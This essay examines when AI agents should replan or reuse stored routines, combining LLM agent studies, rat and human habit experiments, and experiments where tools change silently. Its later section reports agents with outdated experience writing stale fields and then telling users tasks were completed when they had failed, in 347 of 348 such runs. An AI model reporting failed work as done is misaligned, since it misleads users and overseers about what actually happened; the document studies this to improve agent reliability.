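$$C_{\text{plan}}=C_{\text{tokens}}+C_{\text{latency}}+C_{\text{noise}}$$

The three terms are the price of the generated text, the delay, and the instability that comes from changing plans too often. Cautious agents did worse in Tileworld because the world changed while they planned. That can't be the reason here, because the environment paused while the model planned. The likely cause is noise. A language model can produce a different plan each time it is asked, and the agent that planned at every step retraced its path more than any other. This is a reason for boldness that was not tested in Tileworld, and it applies even when planning adds no expense or delay.

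When told to plan only when necessary, the model tended to plan either always or never. Training worked better. Paglieri and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, first on examples that mixed planned and unplanned steps and then by reinforcement learning. It slightly outscored the untrained 70-billion-parameter model (0.387 to 0.379) while producing 85% less text. Reinforcement learning also raised the rate at which the smaller model dropped plans for good reason, but only from 35% to 41%.

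An agent may need to plan only once when it looks things up in databases and documents. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared agents that chose one tool call at a time with agents that wrote the whole plan first and replanned only if a call failed. Accuracy was similar in most of the twenty combinations of model and dataset, and the agents with a full plan generally used a third to half as many tokens. In some combinations, though, one method was much more accurate. Gemini-3-Flash was right 84.5% of the time with a full plan and 69.1% step by step on one dataset, while on another, Qwen3-235B scored ten points higher step by step.

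Gemini's problem when working step by step was that it repeated calls. It made the same call with the same arguments more than once on 29.3% of that dataset's questions, compared with 1.9% when it had a full plan. So an agent can see the result of every action and still not use it.

Otani and colleagues recommend full plans only for well-defined tasks with fairly stable tools. This condition matters because their agent replans only when a tool returns no valid result, so it would not stop if a tool changed but still returned valid results.

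*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to plan around things they can't see. In one test, an agent has to find a coin in a nine-room building without being told how the rooms connect. An "aggressive" agent guesses the connections and plans all the way to the coin, while a "conservative" one plans only over what it has observed. Both found the coin about equally often, but the aggressive agents made many more failed attempts. They saved a worthwhile number of model calls (about 40%) only when they also received statistics about the layout.

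The models treated those statistics almost as facts. When told that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of buildings, for example, an agent would include the connection in its description of the current building. The statistics in the experiment were accurate, so Huang and colleagues could only infer what would happen with wrong ones. The finding is still worrying for cached decisions, because a memory note that old backups are safe to delete doesn't include even a percentage to indicate uncertainty.

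### When the world moves during deliberation

Even new reasoning can be out of date by the time the agent finishes it. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, using three games that keep running while the model thinks. They advanced each game after the model had produced a set number of tokens, so that the results wouldn't depend on the hardware.

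An agent that reasoned at length and then carried out its plan scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens per game step, but 0.05 when it had 4,000. In one game of Snake, it crashed into a wall because it was following a plan for a position the snake had already left. The score of an agent that answered quickly at every step fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. Wen and colleagues did better by running a quick model and a slow model at once. The quick model receives the latest state and the slow model's unfinished reasoning, and the combination scored 0.58 at 4,000 tokens per step.

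Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a single model to manage the balance itself, mainly by inserting new observations into its reasoning as they arrived and by gradually raising the time pressure. They then tested it on an unfamiliar version of Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road, with 50 tokens per game step:

| Training | Won | Hit while still thinking | Lost through a bad move |
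|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Model must act every 50 tokens | 24.2% | 0% | 75.8% |
| Schneider and colleagues' method | 69.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% |

The study tested one small model (4 billion parameters) in two-dimensional games, so its percentages are weak evidence about office work. But the underlying problem also applies there, because conditions can change while an agent reasons. If an agent reads a stock level, reasons for two minutes and then accepts an order, someone else may have bought the last item in between.

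### Replanning on a signal

Kinny and Georgeff's best agent replanned in response to an event, and recent systems that do the same also need few new plans. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent works with a partner and replans when the partner's behaviour contradicts its beliefs about them. In one setting, it replanned twice per episode. Replanning every ten steps took 43 plans for a similar reward, and asking another language model when to replan took 119. In *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), robot controllers called a planner only when progress reports indicated a problem. For one controller, this cut calls during a task from 109.5 to about 2. The saving may grow over a long task, because replanning gets slower as the agent accumulates text to read. *When Replanning Becomes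 the Bottleneck* (2026) proposes a controller to manage this slowdown by deciding whether each call is worthwhile.

Constant replanning is sometimes right, though. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026), a system pushes a block into a target area. It completed 16.9 more tasks on average when it replanned at every step than when it replanned every four steps, and replanning at every step did better in all ten repetitions. A pushed block probably drifts a little from its predicted path all the time, so there is no single event to wait for before replanning.

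### What Tileworld made easy

When a hole vanished in the early simulations, the agent knew immediately, without spending any time or effort to find out. The rule about disappearing targets depends entirely on the agent having this information. Experiments with altered tools show that agents working through software may miss a change even when they look. In the backup case, the rule would not have triggered because the target, the old files, was still on the disk.

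A missed hole also cost only points. The same is true of the coin search, where the simulator rejects an impossible move and leaves the agent where it was. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent reconsiders every $k$ steps at a cost of $c$, the world changes with a small probability $h$ at each step, and every step taken on a stale plan loses $L$. A change goes unnoticed for about $k/2$ steps on average, so the cost per step is

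$$\frac{c}{k}+\frac{hkL}{2},\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad k^*=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{hL}}$$

If reconsidering costs one cent, the world changes once in a thousand steps, and each step taken on an outdated plan loses two cents, the agent should reconsider about every 32 steps. If each outdated step loses $50 instead, the optimal interval $k^*$ falls below one step, so the agent should reconsider before every step.

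Real tasks mix both kinds of step, so a single frequency will suit few of them. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) lists the timing of replanning as an open problem and suggests that an irreversible action may justify checking much sooner than a predictable movement.

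## Habit experiments with animals and people

In the simulations, a designer or a formula set how often the agent reconsidered its plan, but animals determine this themselves. A rat that has repeated an action for long enough may keep doing it after the reason for it is gone. Psychologists call such an action a habit, which a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. Under goal-directed control, the animal instead chooses an action because it knows what the outcome will be and wants that outcome now.

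Habitual and goal-directed actions look alike as long as nothing changes. A hungry rat pressing a lever for food seems purposeful in either case, so experimenters change how much the rat wants the food and see whether its lever pressing changes.

### The outcome-devaluation test

Adams and Dickinson developed the standard test in the early 1980s. It has three steps.

1. Train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, give four daily sessions as an example of short training and fifteen as an example of extensive training.
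2. Make the food unwanted. The rat eats pellets away from the lever and then gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. Some experimenters simply let it eat until it is full.
3. Give the lever back, but deliver no food, and count the presses.

Experimenters leave the lever out of the second step so that the illness can't weaken the pressing directly. They leave the food out of the third step because a rat that pressed, got a pellet and found it disgusting would soon learn to press less, whether or not it had a habit. Without food, the rat will press less only if it combines two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now bad.

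Rats also press less because the food has stopped coming, so the experiment needs a comparison group. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a design in which the control rats get the same pellets and injections, but on separate days, so they never connect the two.

A rat that fails this test has the information it needs. As Bouton points out, it keeps pressing for a pellet that it would refuse if offered it. Language-model agents can behave similarly when they have an updated fact in memory but follow a plan based on the old one.

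### Overtraining and the two systems

After moderate training, rats press a lever much less for food that has made them ill. After extensive training, they press about as much as the control rats. Adams first reported this effect of overtraining, and other researchers have replicated it many times.

Habit formation depends on more than repetition. Rats in the usual set-up can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses, according to Bouton. When his laboratory used a 30-second tone to signal when pressing could earn a reward, rats were still sensitive to devaluation after about 1,054. About half of those tones had ended without a reward. In a further experiment, rats that earned a reward during every tone formed a habit, while rats that had the same number of rewarded presses spread over twice as many tones did not. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to an action once its result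 is predictable. The difference disappeared when the signal was the lever sliding into the box, and Bouton can't fully explain why.

Either kind of control can work without the other, and practice seems to change which one prevails. Drummond and Niv describe rats with damage to the dorsolateral (upper, outer) part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. These rats stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, ignored devaluation even after moderate training.

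Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found the same pattern in 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Mice with two days on the final training schedule pressed less after drinking their fill of the flavour they were pressing for, but overtrained mice, with seven days, did not. In another test, the drink arrived by itself every 20 seconds, but any press restarted the clock and so delayed the drink. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and got fewer drinks. When the researchers suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, overtrained mice adjusted their pressing in both tests.

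Animals can also ignore devaluation for reasons other than habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats responded to devaluation after 16 training sessions and ignored it after 31, as expected, but rats with only two or eight sessions ignored it too. Unlike the overtrained rats, those with two or eight sessions did not clearly distinguish the lever they had trained on from an unfamiliar one, so they had probably not yet learned what the lever did.

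### Stored values and recomputed values

The most influential explanation comes from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent can learn from rewards. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain estimates an action's value by two methods. One, which they call "caching", stores a single number for each action that sums up how well it has turned out. This method is called model-free because it needs no model of the world. The model-based method stores what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and works out the action's value when the animal needs it.

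After each trial, the model-free method moves the stored value $Q$ part of the way towards the reward $r$ that the animal received:

$$Q\leftarrow Q+\alpha\,(r-Q)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Suppose pressing the lever has a stored value of 5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the food is now worth 0. Each trial in which the animal presses and gets the worthless food removes a tenth of what is left, so after $n$ trials

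$$Q_n=5\times0.9^n$$

The stored value is 1.03 after 15 trials and falls below 1 on the 16th. The model-based method multiplies the chance that pressing brings food by the food's current worth, so the result drops to 0 as soon as the animal learns that the food is worth 0, without any presses. In the devaluation test, the rat has no trials with the bad food between steps 2 and 3, so its stored value is still 5 when the test begins.

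The delay is longer when actions come in a sequence. A rat usually has to press the lever and then put its nose into a food tray, and the stored value of pressing is updated from the stored value of the next step instead of from the food. If both values start at 5, the value for the tray still falls below 1 after 16 trials, but the value for the lever takes 29.

Information about the change doesn't correct the stored value either. Drummond and Niv explain that the value is a sum of expected rewards with no record of its parts, so the part that changed can't be removed. The refund routine that contains only the instruction "pay the refund" has the same defect.

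Daw and colleagues propose that when the two methods disagree, the brain uses whichever is less uncertain. The model-based estimate is better early on, because each new fact immediately affects every value that depends on it, but each further step of looking ahead adds error. The stored value starts out poor but improves with experience, and using it requires no looking ahead. In their simulations, the stored value therefore came to control lever pressing after long training, while the model-based method still controlled checking the tray, which is only one step from the food.

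Real rats can also keep performing one step of a sequence while cutting back on another. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment by Balleine and colleagues in which rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When the rats were no longer hungry, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less.

The theory also explains why rats with two levers for two different foods stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Their experience is spread over more actions, and Daw and colleagues assume that old experience becomes less relevant because the task may change. As a result, neither lever's stored value is based on enough recent evidence to control the rat's choice. Zhou and colleagues' certification load rules out memories of rare tasks for a similar reason.

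A stored value's certainty comes from past trials, and an illness in another cage doesn't reduce it. The rat relies on it because its record is long and consistent, even though that record no longer applies. This weakness matters for safety, and vote counters that accumulate credit for an agent's memories go wrong for the same reason.

### Whether thinking is worth the time

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, replace the comparison of uncertainties with a comparison of cost and benefit. In their model, an animal deliberates about action $a$ when

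$$\text{VPI}(a)>\bar R\,\tau$$

VPI, the value of perfect information, is how much the animal can expect to gain by knowing the action's true value. On the right, $\tau$ is the time that deliberation takes and $\bar R$ is the average reward the animal has been earning per unit of time, so their product is the reward the animal gives up by stopping to think.

Suppose an animal earns 2 units of reward a minute and needs 15 seconds to deliberate, so it gives up 0.5 units by deliberating. From experience, it values one lever at 5 units and a second at 4, but there is a 30% chance that the second is really worth 7. Learning the second lever's true value would then gain it 2 units 30% of the time, or 0.6 on average, which is more than the 0.5 it gives up, so it should deliberate. If more experience cuts that chance to 10%, the expected gain falls to 0.2 and it should press the first lever without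 deliberating.

In simulations by Keramati and colleagues, the simulated animals stopped deliberating after nearly 100 trials. An animal adjusted at once if its food went bad after 40 trials, but not if it went bad after 240. This fits an older observation they cite, that rats at a junction in a maze pause and look each way before choosing, and do so less as they learn the maze.

Their model predicts that, with two levers, habit formation depends on whether the rewards are about equally good, because then a small correction could change the choice. If one reward is clearly better, the animal should form a habit even with two levers. In Daw and colleagues' theory, by contrast, the relative value of the rewards makes no difference.

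The benefit of thinking is calculated entirely from the stored record, though, so the decision about whether to think can also become outdated. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge this for spoken instructions, which change what a person knows without changing the stored values. Their simulated rat did eventually start deliberating again during the test. No food was arriving, so its average reward fell and it gave up less by taking time to think. Nothing similar would prompt the agent to reconsider the backup routine, because the routine frees disk space every time.

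### Habits that may store no values

Other researchers doubt that habits store values. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point to a view going back to William James, in which repetition creates a habit whether or not the action was rewarded. Amitai Shenhav, one of the proponents, told the student newspaper The Brown Daily Herald that if habits store values, relearning what the outcome is worth should be enough to change them, but if they don't, people have to relearn the behaviour itself (*Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward*, 2019).

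A simple version of this idea gives each action a strength $H$ between 0 and 1, which rises whenever the animal performs it:

$$H\leftarrow H+\alpha\,(1-H)$$

This formula doesn't include the reward, so with a learning rate of 0.1, sixteen more repetitions of a harmful action raise its strength from 0.9 to 0.98. In the earlier example, sixteen trials were enough to bring the stored value below 1.

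There is evidence in mice that a dopamine signal can strengthen actions without tracking how rewarding they are. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to choose a left or right port according to the pitch of a sound. Dopamine release in the rearmost part of the striatum tracked the mouse's movements. It shrank as the sound came to predict the action, but didn't change when rewards were larger or smaller than expected. Artificially stimulating this signal when a mouse acted on a sound made the mouse favour that action. Their model suggests that the signal can't teach a rewarded task on its own, but can strengthen actions that ordinary reward learning has already selected. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* describes a related model, in which the habit system learns by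 copying what the goal-directed system does.

AI agents have both kinds of store. A memory scored by its successes and failures works like a stored value, and enough bad outcomes can remove it if somebody checks the outcomes. Zhang and colleagues' plan cache is closer to a habit without values, because frequent use keeps a plan in the cache even if its results have become bad.

### Returning a habit to goal-directed control

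Bouton and his colleagues found that rats can return from habit to goal-directed action, although researchers had long tended to treat habit formation as a one-way process. They trained rats extensively to press a lever for either grain or sugar pellets, then surprised half of them with a single session in which they got the other kind. When the experimenters later paired the original pellet with illness, the surprised rats pressed less, while the others kept pressing.

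A surprise unrelated to the lever can have the same effect. In another experiment, rats with a lever-pressing habit got an unexpected half-hour meal of unrelated pellets in their home cage just before the test. They too pressed less for the devalued food.

A change of place can also make a habitual action goal-directed again. Steinfeld and Bouton gave rats a little training in one box, enough for goal-directed lever pressing, and then much more in a second box, until pressing was a habit there. After the reward was devalued, the rats pressed less in the first box but not in the second. In a similar experiment, rats also pressed less in a third box, where they had never pressed a lever before. Bouton concludes that a habit suppresses the earlier knowledge of what the action is for, without erasing it, and that the suppression depends on the surroundings.

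This is the closest biological counterpart to invalidation. The habit loses control of the action, and the animal goes back to an older way of choosing that uses current information. The trigger is much cruder than a guard, because an unrelated meal doesn't indicate whether the pellets are still good to eat. But a crude trigger can respond to changes that nobody thought to list. Developers could copy it by suspending an agent's cached decisions whenever something unexplained happens nearby.

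The method works only if the rat notices the surprise and already knows that the food is bad. AI agents may not meet these conditions. A silent change may give an agent nothing to notice, and a refund agent that deliberates again still needs to know the current limit.

A rat's habit seems to weaken in an unfamiliar box, where the assumptions behind it are least certain. Agents that cache plans are designed to do the opposite, because the cache removes names and other details so that a plan will transfer to new surroundings. It would be safer to require fresh deliberation the first time an agent uses a plan with a new customer, server or account. Most of this evidence comes from one laboratory's work with rats, so it shows little more than that the idea is worth testing.

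### The difficulty of producing habits in people

Researchers have had great trouble showing in a laboratory that practice makes people ignore what an outcome is worth, even though habits are familiar from daily life. In Drummond and Niv's example, someone who has moved house may take the turn to the old address while talking to a friend.

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported the one clear success with the standard test. People pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the 16 people with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while the 15 with three days of training kept pressing for it.

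de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failures to find such an effect. In the first experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and said so. More practice did not make people more likely to go on pressing that pedal. A version with loud noise, a different task with rewards, and two attempts to repeat the snack experiment failed as well. Two other research groups have since failed to repeat it, one of them at several sites and the other in a brain scanner, as in the original.

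One suggested explanation is that a single day of practice already creates a habit, so more practice adds nothing. Both of those later groups found that, after either length of training, most participants did not press less for the unwanted snack. Bouton suggests that people may have formed habits, but something in the procedure switched them back.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) attribute the earlier results to the use of snacks as rewards. People who are full may still want to take food home, or may not have eaten enough to stop liking it, in which case their continued pressing is goal-directed. The researchers therefore used money, and after training, one of the two outcomes lost participants money instead of earning it. Among 107 students, three days of practice again had no more effect than one, but this time most people stopped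 responding for the bad outcome. Those who continued were more likely to have misunderstood the change. Data from the two earlier groups showed a similar link between continued responding and poor devaluation. The researchers had predicted a single group of goal-directed people and the analysis found two, but the results still seriously weaken the claim that one day of practice is enough to form a habit.

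Changing how actions earned a reward, instead of changing the reward itself, didn't reveal habits either. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025), people could press a key when a shape was on the screen. At first, a press had a 60% chance of earning coins and waiting earned nothing. Later, waiting had a 90% chance. Participants practised four times as much with one shape as with another. In the first of three experiments, their rate of pressing fell from 0.90 to 0.38 presses a second for the more practised shape and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. The data were about seven times as likely if the extra practice made no difference as if it did. The other two experiments found no effect of practice either.

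Perhaps people do form habits but can override them when they have time to think. Hardwick and colleagues found support for this in an experiment where people practiced responding to pictures for days, and then the correct responses were changed. People often gave the old response when they had to answer very quickly, but not when they had longer.

In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) tested whether time pressure would also make the devaluation test reveal habits. Two groups of just under 30 people had the same 1,440 practice trials over six days. The correct responses then changed for one group. With less than half a second to prepare, these people were right 89% of the time when the old response still applied and 64% when it didn't. They gave old responses 28 percentage points less often when they had more than 1.1 seconds.

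For the other group, one of the rewards lost its value and people had to withhold the response that earned it. These old responses did not become less common when people had more time, and if anything increased slightly. A measure that adjusted for people's general tendency to respond fell a little with more time, but much less than in the first group. So time pressure reveals an old response when people have to replace it with a new one, but not clearly when they only have to withhold it.

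A smaller finding from the same experiment may be more relevant to agents. At the start of training, people remembered which reward went with which picture 93% of the time. Before the final test this had dropped to 79%, although their responses were almost always correct. An agent's saved skill can similarly keep its steps but lose the premise behind them. There was some sign that people who remembered less made more slips.

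These findings are compatible with people having habits. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) draw on several fields to argue that habits are real and independent of goals, and that they activate quickly and resist change. The remapping results fit that description. But the stronger claim that practice alone makes people insensitive to what an outcome is worth, even when they have time to think, is not well supported. Citing "overtraining causes habits" as an established law of human behaviour and then extending it to software would therefore be a mistake.

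### Familiar methods that hide better ones

Einstellung is a German word for a mental set, and psychologists use it for a tendency to keep using a familiar method when a better one is available. Abraham Luchins published the best-known experiments in 1942. He asked people to measure an amount of water using three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, the solution is to fill the second jar, then pour off the first jar once and the third jar twice:

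$$127-21-3-3=100$$

After several problems that could be solved by the same method, Luchins gave people jars holding 23, 49 and 3 units and asked them to measure out 20. The practised method works, since $49-23-3-3=20$, but so does the shorter $23-3=20$. Most people who had practised used the long method, while people without the practice nearly always found the short one. Luchins then set a problem that only the short method could solve, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, and many of the practised group failed it.

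Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet found something similar in skilled chess players in 2008. The players saw a position with two winning sequences, one well known and the other shorter but less familiar. Many found the familiar win and said they were looking for a better one, but recordings of their eye movements showed that they kept looking at squares from the first solution.

Einstellung differs from the kind of habit the devaluation test detects, because people in the Einstellung experiments still wanted the outcome and were thinking about how to reach it. The old method influenced their deliberation but didn't replace it. Simply asking an AI agent to think again may therefore not be enough, because if the old plan is still in its context, its new reasoning may stay close to that plan.

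### What carries over to AI agents

The arithmetic of stored values is the same for animals and AI agents. Any system, whether a striatum or a database, that keeps a conclusion without its reasons has to relearn it from experience or work it out again when one of those reasons changes. In both cases, the value of better information can also be compared with the burden of thinking, which is mostly model calls for an agent and missed meals for a rat.

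The devaluation test would transfer well to AI agents. An experimenter could let a refund agent handle requests until it had stored a routine, then tell it in a separate conversation that the refund limit had fallen to $50. The experimenter would then request an $80 refund and record the agent's choice before any result came back. For comparison, a second agent would get an irrelevant announcement instead. The human studies suggest also checking whether the first agent can state the new limit when asked and whether it has some other reason to pay. If it knows the limit, has no other reason to pay and still does, the stored routine is very likely the cause.

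Overtraining in animals only loosely resembles how software agents come to repeat a plan. A rat needs hundreds of rewarded presses to form a habit, but software can store a plan after one success and replay it just as rigidly the second time as the thousandth. A language model that reads its own past successes might still become less likely to detect changes as those successes accumulate, which experiments could test by changing an agent's tools. Most agents have no equivalent of the brain's separate regions for habitual and goal-directed control, and they don't return to goal-directed control after a surprise unless a developer builds in a way to do so.

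So far, model behavior has also only been shown to resemble Einstellung, people's tendency to keep using a familiar method. A model that does this may be copying an example in its prompt, following a pattern from its training, or obeying an instruction to reuse what worked. Researchers can separate these causes by deleting the example and running the same task again. Luchins could not do this with people who had already solved his jar problems.

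## Experiments that change an agent's tools after it has learned them

Testing whether an agent's earlier success makes it fail later requires running the same task with and without that success. *Experience Rot* (Xu and colleagues, November 2026), the source of the calendar example, made this comparison. After a tool changed without notice, agents that had used it before failed most tasks, while agents new to it mostly succeeded.

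### Services with two versions

Xu and colleagues built a calendar, a task list and a mail client. Each has two versions that differ in one detail.

| Change | Version A | Version B | Visible in the tool's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name | "attendees" | "guests" | Yes |
| Structure | End time | Duration in minutes | Yes |
| Value | "urgent" to "low" | "p0" to "p3" | Yes |
| Priority | 1 is highest | 4 is highest | No |
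| Weekday | 0 is Monday | 0 is Sunday | No |
| Month | 1 is January | 0 is January | No |
| Duration | Minutes | Seconds | No |

The changes of meaning in these experiments match differences found in real software. Python counts weekdays from Monday, while JavaScript counts them from Sunday. In the task manager Todoist, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and priority 4 is the highest in others.

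All the changes are silent, meaning that a service returns the same acceptance for a call in the old form as for a correct call. It ignores unrecognized fields, leaves the record unchanged if a value is unrecognized, and interprets numbers by their new meaning. The agent can still find out what happened by searching the current documentation before it writes, or by doing a read-back, which means inspecting the stored result afterwards.

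Agents with experience first did one task, such as scheduling an event, and repeated it until they succeeded. They then got another task of the same kind in the same conversation. The service stayed the same between the two tasks for agents with valid experience and changed for agents with out-of-date experience. Agents with no experience did only the final task. Xu and colleagues ran every change in both directions, so a difference in difficulty between the versions can't explain the results. They tested six models (Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B, and the Flash versions of DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8) in a total of 12,624 runs and excluded 136 of them, mostly because the agent never completed the earlier task.

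One run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash went like this:

1. On version A, the agent schedules an event and puts the participants, Frank and Paul, in the "attendees" field. The calendar stores both.
2. The calendar switches to version B. The tool definition that comes with the next request lists "guests" and no longer lists "attendees".
3. The user asks for a one-hour "Security Review" with Grace and Erin.
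4. The agent writes "attendees" again. The calendar accepts the call and stores an event without participants.
5. The agent tells the user that it has scheduled the event.

Without the earlier task, the same model read the same definition, wrote "guests" and succeeded.

### How much the old experience hurt

The table shows success on the final task. "Complete" documentation states what every field and value means. "Incomplete" documentation gives only a range, such as "an integer from 1 to 4". In that case, the user explains the meaning in the earlier request but not in the final one.

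| Documentation and change | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete; field or value, listed only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete; field or value, listed in the tool's definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Complete; meaning of a number | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Incomplete; meaning of a number | 63% | 100% | 23% |

When the documentation was incomplete, agents without experience had to guess. They did well when the service matched the usual convention and badly otherwise. For example, they succeeded every time when durations were in minutes, but only 17% of the time when durations were in seconds.

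Those guesses make the incomplete case the fairest test of whether experience is worth keeping. Experience adds 37 percentage points if nothing has changed and takes away 40 if something has. If all failures are equally bad, an agent should rely on its experience when the chance of a change is below about 48%. Most tools don't change that often between two uses, so the result gives little reason to prefer agents without memory. It is more worrying that agents behaved the same way whether or not their experience was still valid.

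Agents with experience of a tool mostly stopped checking its documentation. Agents without experience searched the documentation before their first write in every run where only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70% of runs that depended on the meaning of a number and had complete documentation. Agents with experience did so in at most 6% of runs. Old documentation left in the conversation can't fully explain this, because agents that had never looked anything up also repeated the old field. For the two calendar changes that were visible in the tool definition, 135 of 144 agents had done the earlier task without looking anything up, and 61% of these still repeated the old field.

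The agents' reasoning before the first write gave little warning. Among runs with any such reasoning, the agent referred to the earlier task in 25% of those with out-of-date experience and 24% of those with valid experience. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the current definition no longer listed a field and used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

Users would have had little warning either. With complete documentation, agents with out-of-date experience failed 348 times and reported the task as done in 347 of those runs. With incomplete documentation they did so in 92% of failures. (Xu and colleagues classified the replies by keywords, so these counts may be slightly off.)

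Whether an agent recovered depended almost entirely on whether it read back what it had written. Where the tool definitions listed the fields, or a number had changed its meaning, 281 runs with complete documentation began with the old usage. Of these, 94 of the 97 that then read back the result succeeded, compared with one of the 184 that didn't. Qwen3.8-Flash, the best model, read back after every write and succeeded every time, although its first write used the old form in 88% of runs. MiniMax-M3 never read back and succeeded in 5% of runs.

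In one harmless change, Xu and colleagues switched the mail client's default for whether a reply goes only to the sender or to everyone. Agents with out-of-date experience still succeeded in every run because they stated the recipients explicitly. Anyone who writes skills can easily protect a stored routine from this sort of change by having it state its choices explicitly.

### More experience and other kinds of memory

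In this experiment, past successes made a language model less likely to notice a change. Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded 46% of the time with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three and 26% with ten. Documentation searches fell from 4% of runs to none. Agents with valid experience succeeded at least 97% of the time throughout. This looks like overtraining in rats or Einstellung in people, but a simpler explanation is that ten examples in a prompt are easier to copy than one. Xu and colleagues make no claim about a shared mechanism.

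They also stored the experience outside the conversation. For this setup, they changed the tasks so that an agent needed its memory to complete them. For example, a user might first say "These two people are my review panel" and later ask for an event with "my review panel".

| Where the experience was | Valid | Out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% |
| Memory file, written by the agent | 99% | 72% |
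| The three best-matching notes from that file | 96% | 76% |
| Skill (a script and a note) | 91% | 61% |

Agents with no memory succeeded in only 3–10% of these tasks, far less often than agents with outdated memories. Wiping an agent's memory after every update would therefore be a poor remedy here.

When agents relied on out-of-date experience, at least 95% of their first writes still contained the right content, such as the right participants. The outdated part was how to call the tool, which the agents had recorded alongside the facts. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files contained the old field or value, as did 92% of the notes that went with skills. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' plan cache stores the procedure and looks up the facts again. Both facts and procedures can go out of date, so a developer has to consider which is more likely to change.

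Notes did less damage than the conversation did. Agents working from notes searched the documentation in 24–34% of runs, compared with 2% for agents working from the conversation. Xu and colleagues didn't test why. A note may be harder to copy than an actual call, which would make the agent think about what to write.

### What the remedies achieved and what they cost

Xu and colleagues tried several additions for agents that had out-of-date experience in the conversation. The table covers the fully documented runs. With valid experience and no additions, agents succeeded every time and needed 2.9 model calls per task. The "system prompt" is the standing text a model receives before the conversation.

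| Addition | Success | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 |
| System prompt: "check the reference documentation" before writing | 29% | 4.0 |
| The same instruction in the task message | 99% | 3.7 |
| Documentation in the system prompt | 54% | 3.5 |
| Documentation in the tool's description | 55% | 3.6 |
| Documentation in the task message | 99% | 2.9 |
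| Service returns the stored object after each write | 79% | 4.6 |
| Instruction to read back and correct | 91% | 6.5 |

Announcing the change barely helped. The notice gave the date of the update and referred the agent to the documentation, but it appeared in the tools' descriptions, where agents also tended to overlook the documentation. A notice next to the user's request might have worked better, but nobody has tried it in this setting.

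Announcements helped a great deal in Zhou and colleagues' experiments with edited facts because the software withdrew the affected memory as soon as a notice arrived. In the experiments with changed tools, the notice was only more text for the model to read. An organisation that knows about a change should probably have its software act on it instead of relying on the agent to work out what the change means. Labelling a memory file with the service version had a similarly small effect, cutting the loss from out-of-date experience from 27 points to 20. Putting the current documentation next to the file cut it to 10.

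The effect of an instruction to check the documentation depended on where it appeared. In the system prompt, it lowered the success rate from 46% to 29%. Agents followed it in 98% of the earlier tasks but only 4% of the final ones. By then the conversation contained the old documentation, which probably made the old usage look better supported. Placing the same instruction at the end of the task message made every agent search.

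These simple remedies fail when the documentation doesn't contain the answer. With incomplete documentation, the instruction in the task message again made every agent search, but success rose only from 23% to 25%. The instruction to read back raised success to 69%, but agents made 10.6 model calls per task, compared with 3.1 for agents with valid experience. Checks also add computation when nothing has changed. For agents whose experience was still valid, the instruction to read the documentation raised model calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and input text by 40%.

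Showing the agent the result of its write is less reliable than telling it to check. When the service returned the stored object after every write, 77 runs still failed. In 59 of them, the returned object clearly showed the wrong state, but the agent did not write again.

### Why hand-written histories hide the problem

Researchers who study agents' memories often write an agent's history by hand instead of having the agent produce it by doing tasks. Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on the same tasks. Out-of-date experience lowered success by 54 points when it came from the agent's own earlier task, but by only 11 points when it came from a hand-written task that ended with a read-back.

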